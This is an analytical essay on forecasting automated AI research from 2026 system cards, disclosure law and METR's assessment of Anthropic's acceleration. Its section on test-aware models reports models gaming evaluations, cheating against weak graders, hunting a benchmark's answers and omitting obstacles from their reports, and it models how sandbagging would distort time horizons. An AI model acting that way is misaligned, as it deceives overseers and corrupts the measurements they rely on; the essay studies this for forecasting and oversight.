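Forecasters can learn more from the 2026 system cards about how models are related than about how much compute went into them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. A forecaster can therefore attribute the difference between their scores to the extra computation Pro uses when answering. Counting Pro as a new generation would make progress in training look faster than it was.

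Executives sometimes reveal more than system cards do. According to commenters on Greenblatt's post, Elon Musk said that his company's Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters and that it was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion. They also reported his estimate that Anthropic's Opus has about 5 trillion. Musk's figures for his own models are useful evidence, although he had a commercial interest in them. His figure for Opus is an outsider's guess.

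Developers of open-weight models can't keep the number of parameters secret, because anyone who downloads the model can count them. Commenters on Greenblatt's post wrote that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. The downloaded files don't reveal the number of training tokens, so forecasters still depend on the developer for that figure. If GLM-5 was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, its training took about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If it was trained on twice as many, it took about 7.1 × 10^24, which is about a seventieth of Greenblatt's lower guess for Mythos Preview.

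## What the documents leave out

Developers leave training compute out of their system cards, along with most models they haven't released, tests that have become too easy, and findings they can't support well enough to publish. Some of these omissions make the automation of AI research look further away than it is and others make it look closer, so forecasters can't correct for all of them by moving their dates in one direction.

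### Delay and missing cards

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the system card came out, so anyone who dated the model's abilities by the card's release put them six weeks too late. This error matters most for forecasts of the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), because a company could reach either milestone with a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

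A constant delay before models are announced shifts a forecast by the length of that delay without changing the estimated rate of progress, but a shrinking delay makes progress look too fast. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally about 42 months after GPT-4 finished training, but the two models were announced only 37 months apart. A trend line through the announcement dates is therefore about 15 percent too steep. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and the end of training isn't the same event as the start of internal use.

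System cards sometimes contain a clue to the delay before a model's release. Anthropic listed May 2026 as Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, which is roughly the date of its latest training data, and released the model on 24 July. The finished model was therefore less than three months old at release, although staff may have used unfinished versions earlier.

Models that a company never releases usually get no system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model it didn't make generally available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. Because the cards usually omit internal models, timelines based on them are too late.

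Companies have also released models before publishing a card, or without one. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI launched its deep research agent on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. That April it released GPT-4.1 with no card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

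A three-week delay hardly affects a forecast of something years away, and people could use all three products in the meantime. The GPT-4.1 case could matter more. If companies skip cards for unremarkable models, large advances will be overrepresented in the cards they do publish, and a forecaster who reads only cards will expect AC too early.

### Early versions and short tests

Outside testers often get an unfinished version of the model. Unfinished versions are usually weaker, so results from them push timelines later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, dealt with this for Opus 5 by testing a pre-release version and then, Anthropic reports, rerunning all its evaluations on the released one.

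Short access has a similar effect. OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with o3 before releasing it in April 2025, and METR said it would expect higher scores with more work on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Twelve days before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought the process behind the decision was "breaking down". Some checks had used partly trained versions, and one test had not brought out the model's best performance.

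A score from a short test is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do. The shortfall probably grows over time, since a model that needs a week to do its best work can't do it in a three-day test. If tests stay the same length while models take on longer jobs, measured progress will be slower than real progress.

### What developers choose to report

The capabilities chapter of the Mythos Preview card has sections on 12 benchmarks. The Opus 5 card, published three and a half months later, has sections on only three of them (SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp). It has no section on Terminal-Bench 2.0 or GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it uses a new version of OSWorld, a test of computer use.

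When developers drop a saturated test, readers lose little information about the newest model, but the test that replaces it introduces a bias. Developers tend to adopt tests on which their models still have room to improve, and a given gain in ability raises scores most on such tests. On the three invented benchmarks used to explain capability indices, Model Q scored 32 points higher than Model P on Middle, but only 4 points higher on Easy and 13 on Hard. A company that reported only Middle would give readers an exaggerated idea of the gain, even though its scores were correct. An index that allows for difficulty corrects this at least partly.

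Launch announcements are more selective than cards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports new highs on several tests, and at least two of the benchmarks it uses, GDPval v2 and LifeVal, are the company's own. The card for the same models includes less favorable results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI found that both models had become more likely to leave out obstacles when describing their work, and less resistant in early tests to attempts to get around their rules. An automated coder is less useful if its accounts of finished work are unreliable. A forecaster who read only the announcement would not have known about this problem and would probably have predicted dates that were too early.

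The wording of threshold decisions has the opposite effect. In September, Anthropic wrote in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Like the statement in the August risk report, this would be true if the speed-up were just under 2×. It would also be true if the speed-up were larger but brief, or caused by people rather than AI.

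Readers also can't check a decision if they don't know what result would have reversed it. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. He thought most of these decisions were good, but he wanted to know how high the biological scores needed to be to cross the threshold. Without that number, forecasters can't tell whether the next model is likely to cross it.

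When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the Opus 5 system card, it said it did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it hadn't substantiated. Withholding unsubstantiated claims is good practice, but the first signs that AI is speeding up research are likely to be impressions and unfinished measurements, so they will appear in system cards late.

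### Incentives in both directions

Looking advanced helps a company attract customers, investors and staff. But the company also has reasons to stay below a capability threshold, because crossing one can cost money or delay a release. For example, OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2 Critical for cybersecurity and tightened their default restrictions. According to Infobae, the company admitted that these restrictions made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work.

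Because of these incentives, benchmark results are more likely to make AI look too advanced, and threshold verdicts are more likely to make it look too far from danger. Anthropic's cautious verdict in the Mythos 5.2 card and its bolder statement to investors fit this pattern, so a forecaster should ask who each was meant for.

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interests. If OpenAI would announce a record on some benchmark whether progress was fast or slow, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A High rating for self-improvement brings extra duties, so it should count for more, and Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting it. But the rating also partly serves OpenAI's interests, because a model that helps to build better models is attractive to investors.

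Companies probably face more pressure to understate their models' capabilities as the models approach the most important thresholds. If a government believed a company was about to automate its own research, it might step in, and a rival might speed up. Forecasters should therefore put less trust in a company's claim that its model is below a threshold when the model is close to it, even though that is when they most want to rely on the claim.

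### Models that recognise tests

Many models now detect that they are being tested and mention it in the reasoning they write before answering. To measure what difference this makes, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

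All six models did worse in the test when they thought someone was watching, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8 percent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. In an experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that just telling a model it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose had large, opposite effects.

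Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. The scores were therefore useful for ranking the models, even though they were inaccurate measures of how well each one behaved. However, the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and the comparison covered only six models.

In the 2026 cards, awareness of being tested mostly rises from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than earlier models did, and OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. But Opus 5 voiced suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not know why. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found cases where Opus 5 considered how a grader would see its answer but didn't write this down, so a model may mention tests less often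 without noticing them less often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the same possibility for its models in general.

The problem extends beyond American companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

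Most of this evidence is about behaviour, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. To update timelines, forecasters need to know how it affects tests of ability. A model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, perhaps because it expects a high score on a dangerous skill to lead to more monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no sandbagging by Opus 5, though monitoring can miss it.

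A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. In a few cases, Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web search benchmark, and tracked down the benchmark's answers. The effect was small: after improving its checks, Anthropic lowered the model's best multi-agent score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

A more recent experiment found a much larger change in behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and these figures come from one environment. On an ordinary coding task with a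 weak grader, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. If the result holds up, a benchmark that counts undetected cheating as success will understate the progress from 5.1 to 5.2, because the older model gets more of its points by cheating.

METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how much such effects could move a forecast. METR's time horizons for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 70 minutes at 80 percent, imply a β of about 0.6. The other two rows of the table are invented and are based on the assumption that the behaviour is equally common on tasks of every length.

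| What the model does | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Always does its honest best | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Deliberately fails a tenth of the tasks it could complete | 8.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| Fools the grader on a tenth of the tasks it can't complete | 17.5 hours | 88 minutes |

At four months per doubling, the sandbagging in the second row would make the predicted date nearly seven months later in a forecast based on the 80 percent horizon, and about two months later in one based on the 50 percent horizon. Forecasters of AC often use the 80 percent horizon, which is the more sensitive of the two to sandbagging here. If the rate of sandbagging stayed the same from model to model, the trend would be unaffected. But the rate may well change, since OpenAI warns that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

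### AI's part in the cards

Developers now use AI models for much of the work that goes into system cards. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises Anthropic for using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem, but the article argues that it had not resolved it. By July the practice had spread. For the Opus 5 card, Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. Claude models then read around 400 of them in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. Mythos 5 judged the results of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit.

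Mythos 5 also compared a nearly final draft of the alignment section with discussions in Anthropic's internal Slack channels. It found the draft honest and often self-critical, but pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents and understated how often Opus 5 took back confident claims. Anthropic revised the section in response.

This review is an unusually direct check on the gap between what a company knows and what it publishes, although the company's own model carried it out and it covered only alignment. A similar published review of the pages on AI research would be more useful to forecasters.

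It is hard to say which way the use of AI in preparing system cards biases timelines. AI lets Anthropic examine far more evidence than its staff could read. However, models with similar training may share blind spots, and if an AI judge misses the tested model's tricks, scores will be too high and forecasts too early. A change of judge between cards can also look like a change in the tested models. If AI shortens the time it takes to write a card, the card comes out sooner and progress seems to speed up slightly more.

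### Comparing companies

A forecaster who wants to know which company is closest to AC will find few figures she can compare directly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement gives a result for GDPval v2, an internal test of professional work, while the Opus 5 card gives one for GDPval-AA, a different test with a similar name. OpenAI reports results on FrontierCode 2.0, and Anthropic reports them on FrontierCode. The GPT-6.2 card also includes an OpenAI version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and there is no reason to expect a score on it to indicate the same level of capability as the same score on Anthropic's version.

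Two companies can run the same test and measure different things. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, at 5 percent of the cost. That comparison is useful to a business choosing a product, but someone forecasting what a company could do regardless of expense would want to see both models run with the same large budget.

The cards also differ in how much they contain. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card thin and guarded compared with Anthropic's, and doubted that its tests would have caught a new dangerous ability. He wants every company to run every test that any of them runs. Until then, outside tests and the public ECI are the best basis for comparison. A forecaster who instead takes the most striking figure from each company's card will tend to expect AC too early, because she is picking the highest of several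 noisy measurements.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an independent rating run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had also changed some of the criteria. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with most of the leading developers in between. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that readers can compare the evidence and look for gaps.

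Documents from a highly rated company may not be useful for timelines. IBM discloses a great deal, but its models are not near the frontier. Low disclosure by a leading company affects forecasts more. Anthropic publishes the most about the pace of its own research, so forecasters have the most to say about Anthropic and could easily miss a competitor that was further ahead but published less.

### What the law requires

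Publishing system cards used to be entirely voluntary. Some of it is now compulsory, but the law requires developers to give some of the most useful information to officials instead of the public.

| Rules | What companies publish | What only the authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework; with each new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; reports of serious safety incidents |
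| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, which companies choose to sign | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model report; model size and training compute on request |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys the model. The requirement applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would fall below the compute threshold by a factor of about 30. A three-week gap like Google's would now break the law if the model was above that threshold. However, the law exempts access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company might still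 argue that a release it calls experimental qualifies.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That should make plain statements in the cards more trustworthy, though it may lead lawyers to prefer vague ones. The law allows companies to redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

New York's law closely follows California's and had not taken effect by December 2026, so it did not apply to any card published up to then. Neither state requires companies to publicly disclose models they use only internally. California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks from such use, and these might contain the earliest official sign that a company is automating its research.

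The EU code demands more information from companies but makes less of it public. Companies that sign send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. Meta declined to sign. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers both the code and California's law. Under the code, the AI Office can ask for a model's training compute, so European officials may have a figure that forecasters have to guess from chip counts and prices.

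## METR's inspection of Anthropic and the forecasts it changed

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic and examined much of the evidence that the company leaves out of its system cards. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research.

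### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. METR also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. According to the list quoted on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic shared:

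- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of training compute, and of how efficiently Anthropic had used it over the years
- headcount, and which staff were behind which advances
- the amount of code that staff merged and the company's spending on AI agents
- surveys of productivity by team, and documents about research that AI had done on its own

These records let METR test several explanations for faster progress, such as more computing power or more staff. But Anthropic refused a few requests, and the interviews left out the most sensitive topics. METR also depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers who collected and analyzed data and commented on the work.

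Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down and most of the reasoning about AI's share of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

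Readers therefore have to treat much of the assessment as expert testimony. One reason to give it weight is that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own forecast. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so even a reader with the full report might have reached a different conclusion.

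### Twice the earlier rate

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judged that overall progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave this estimate a wider range, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

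The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects noise in the data but not every choice METR made in its analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied those choices, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out around 2. A forecaster should probably use the range of 1.3 to 3, because it allows for errors in the method as well as in the scores.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a written marking scheme can judge the answer. METR gives this as one reason the true acceleration might be smaller, in a list of limitations that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Another reason is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

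METR also lists reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores had not started rising much faster even as AI began to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The index may therefore overstate or understate the acceleration, and it provides little evidence about work that requires judgement, which is what SAR mainly depends on.

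### Three unreleased models

Anthropic had already published most of the trend. According to Infobae, Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

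The new models mattered more than the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests, because they helped show whether progress had jumped once or sped up. Readers who knew only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz doubted this but considered it a valid reading of the public scores.

The two readings predict different scores for later models. Based on the Opus 4.7 card, the old trend rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If the jump was a one-off, a frontier model in October 2026 should still be about 6 points above the old trend. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025, the model should be about 12 points above it. The calculation is rough because AECI scores shift between cards, but the 6-point difference between the predictions is large even on such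 an uncertain scale. Models trained in the autumn are therefore much better evidence than another test of Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reads the internal models as ruling out a one-off jump.

Forecasters who followed Anthropic's documents closely had seen similar figures for months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it says about pace |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Leading indicators point to less than 2× |
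| August | Private risk report | One indicator implies 1.97×, by METR's calculation |
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5×, according to thezvi |
| Before METR's assessment | Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7× |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9× on the index, about 2× overall |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 card | This model has not met the threshold, but the judgement is "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Filing for investors | The company has met the threshold |

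The main change during the autumn was how much Anthropic told the public. The figures of 1.5 and 1.9 don't show the pace rising, because they come from different measurements and the 1.5 is a minimum. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

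### Why METR credits AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs were still getting bigger, but they had also grown every year under the old trend. Compute would have had to grow much faster than before to explain the change.

Greenblatt assumes that compute accounts for a third of progress. If the other two thirds had continued at the old pace, compute's contribution would have had to quadruple for the overall pace to double (2/3 + 4/3 = 2). Training runs grow fivefold a year, so quadrupling compute's contribution would have required them to grow 625-fold (5^4) in a single year. METR had Anthropic's compute records and would almost certainly have noticed such growth. The calculation is only illustrative, since Anthropic redacted the figures METR used.

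Rodriguez explains that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think these could account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate is for the speed-up at that time, not the whole year's extra progress.

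The evidence METR could publish for AI's role is suggestive at best. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers said AI had sped up work in their own areas a lot. One described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. The timing is only partly convincing, because models released in late 2025 were mostly the product of earlier work and the new coding abilities can't have done much to improve them. This fits METR's view that other causes were important at first.

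AI still mainly assisted researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life", according to KSL. If that is right, Anthropic doubled its pace well before AI could replace its researchers, which METR had thought possible and Anthropic had thought unlikely.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express says this was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

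The two corrections used earlier for overstated surveys give very different results for the poll. If people overstate their productivity by a factor of 1.5, 12× becomes 8×. If they overstate the time saved by 40 percentage points, it becomes about 2.1×. Using these figures as the labour acceleration in Greenblatt's formula gives an overall pace of 2.4× and 1.3× respectively. The poll is therefore consistent with METR's estimate, as METR said, but also with almost any other figure in METR's range.

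METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The finding may matter more to a forecast of SAR than the 2× estimate, since a doubled pace would have a much smaller effect if computing power for experiments soon ran short than if the pace kept rising.

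### From METR's estimate to 1.7×

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model uses only the acceleration that AI causes, so the group first had to remove acceleration from other causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at 1.7× in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the AI-driven pace is 1.72×. Starting from 2× instead gives 1.8× if the 80 percent applies to the extra pace, or 1.74× if it applies to the logarithm (2^0.8).

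A pace of 1.7× would require making staff more than 1.7 times as productive. The table shows the same arithmetic for different estimates of the overall pace, along with the labour acceleration each would require under Greenblatt's formula.

| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Pace due to AI, if AI causes 80% of the speed-up | Labour acceleration required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.7× |
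| 1.4× | 1.32× | 2.0× |
| 1.9× | 1.72× | 3.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 9.3× |

The bottom of METR's range is not far above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55× for Mythos Preview in April, and would not have surprised most forecasters. The top would have astonished them, because it would mean AI was helping Anthropic as much as if everyone there worked nine times faster.

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts made it look very unlikely that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7× by November. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, the chance was less than 4 percent. His simple calculation from August suggests why. It would bring coding uplift to only about 2.5× by mid-November, while Greenblatt's formula requires about 3.7× across all research work for a pace of 1.7×, and coding is only part of that work. The group's full model allows for faster growth than this calculation, but it would still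 have needed an unusual combination of assumptions to reach 1.7×.

### Filtering the simulations

The group kept its existing model and discarded the simulations that did not match the new estimate. If Kokotajlo had run 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7× by November, and the new forecast would come from those. In the remaining runs, the median date for SAR is February 2027. AI in these runs already has good research taste, typically matching the median human researcher by September 2026, and each improvement then speeds up the next.

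The group also tried requiring the acceleration to have been about 1.2× in May, close to the 1.18× implied by Greenblatt's guess in April. This made the dates later because it removed many of the most explosive runs. Most of the runs that reached 1.7× in November had been speeding up faster than a rise from 1.2× to 1.7× in six months.

Filtering this way treats 1.7× as known, but METR's range is wide. A forecaster who trusted the August model should be slower to accept an estimate to which it gave such a low probability. Suppose she thinks a true figure of at least 1.7× would make METR's result five times as likely as a lower figure would. Her odds for 1.7× or more rise from 4:96 to 20:96, which is a probability of only 17 percent. METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely for her to reach 50 percent.

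The group's larger revision makes sense if it trusts METR's evidence a great deal or has lost trust in its own model, and it had reason for both. METR had seen far more than any outsider. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and examine both its structure and its parameters to find out why, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. If the model lacks whatever caused the acceleration, the surviving runs match November's figure for the wrong reasons, and their dates for SAR deserve less weight.

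### The dates and the new forecast

The group also made several simpler forecasts, which together give a range of about a year.

| Method | What it assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | No further speed-up from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of labour uplift | Exponential growth continues | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | No speed-up from automation | Late 2027 |
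| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | Staff reports are accurate | December 2027 |
| The same, with a different starting point | No meaningful automation a year ago | July 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered simulations | AI-driven pace of 1.7× in November | February 2027 |

The first method shows how much of the change comes from the faster pace alone. It has no feedback loop but still puts SAR in 2027. Davidson's model is much less informative on that point, since it assumes the feedback loop works and then calculates how long it takes.

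The group thinks the staff reports may be too optimistic and that an exponential curve may rise too slowly near full automation. The method based on Anthropic's automation figures depends just as much on the choice of curve. Rodriguez says Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in the year and about a quarter by August, still under supervision. If the share rose from 1 to 25 percent in six months, a straight line reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches 90 percent in early 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to automate or to do without supervision.

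The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the methods describe the same company over the same year, and several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 turned out to be unusual, most of the dates would move later.

After considering these results and other evidence, all the forecasters expected SAR to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The earliest forecast in August had been Kokotajlo's, which gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest single influence, and calculated that AI's effect on progress was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly because they thought the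 subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

### How other forecasters reacted

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

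That conclusion depends on how one reads the policy. METR's estimates of about 2× and 80 percent seem sufficient if AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, as Cotra reads it. If AI had to cause a doubling by itself, the AI Futures Project's 1.7× would fall short. The Opus 5.5 card used this stricter test when it reported no sustained "AI-attributable 2×" acceleration, so its conclusion about the threshold could contradict Cotra's even if their estimates of the pace matched.

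Cotra estimated that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about ten times to double the overall pace. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3×. Her figure is higher partly because she allows for diminishing returns, which his formula leaves out. She noted that ten times was surprisingly close to the 12× from the staff polls, but METR considers those polls weak, so the match should probably count for little. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

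Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and in April Redwood Research had published his view that a labour acceleration of 4× was very unlikely. Put into his own formula, METR's central estimate gives about 3.8×. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

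In April, Greenblatt said what his medians would be if 4× were true. Counted from November 2026, they would fall in early 2028 for the Automated Coder (AC) and in spring 2029 for AI matching people at AI research as a whole. The AI Futures Project's date for SAR is more than a year earlier than the spring 2029 date. A forecaster who expects the skills beyond coding to take longer can therefore accept METR's estimate without accepting SAR in 2027.

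Mowshowitz updated only slightly, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks. He had already concluded that progress had sped up, based on the cards and what people at the labs were saying. Others reacted more strongly. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year.

### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the index scores support a smaller acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he found progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before.

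The figures from Anthropic's cards lead to a similar result. A year at 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points adds about 26 points. Subtracting the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the trend leaves 20, or 1.5 times the old rate. But this makes the acceleration look too small, because earlier Claude models also improved partly through larger training runs, and the old rate still includes those gains. The true effect of Ord's correction is therefore probably smaller, unless the Mythos run was much bigger for its time than earlier ones.

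Shlegeris replied that the index was the main part of METR's case that Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This describes METR's position fairly, since METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because they can't examine that evidence. Ord's objection addresses only part of the case, so it can't refute METR's conclusion.

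A second objection comes from METR's own analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4×. This may be because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so that comparing the two understates Anthropic's progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he ended up convinced.

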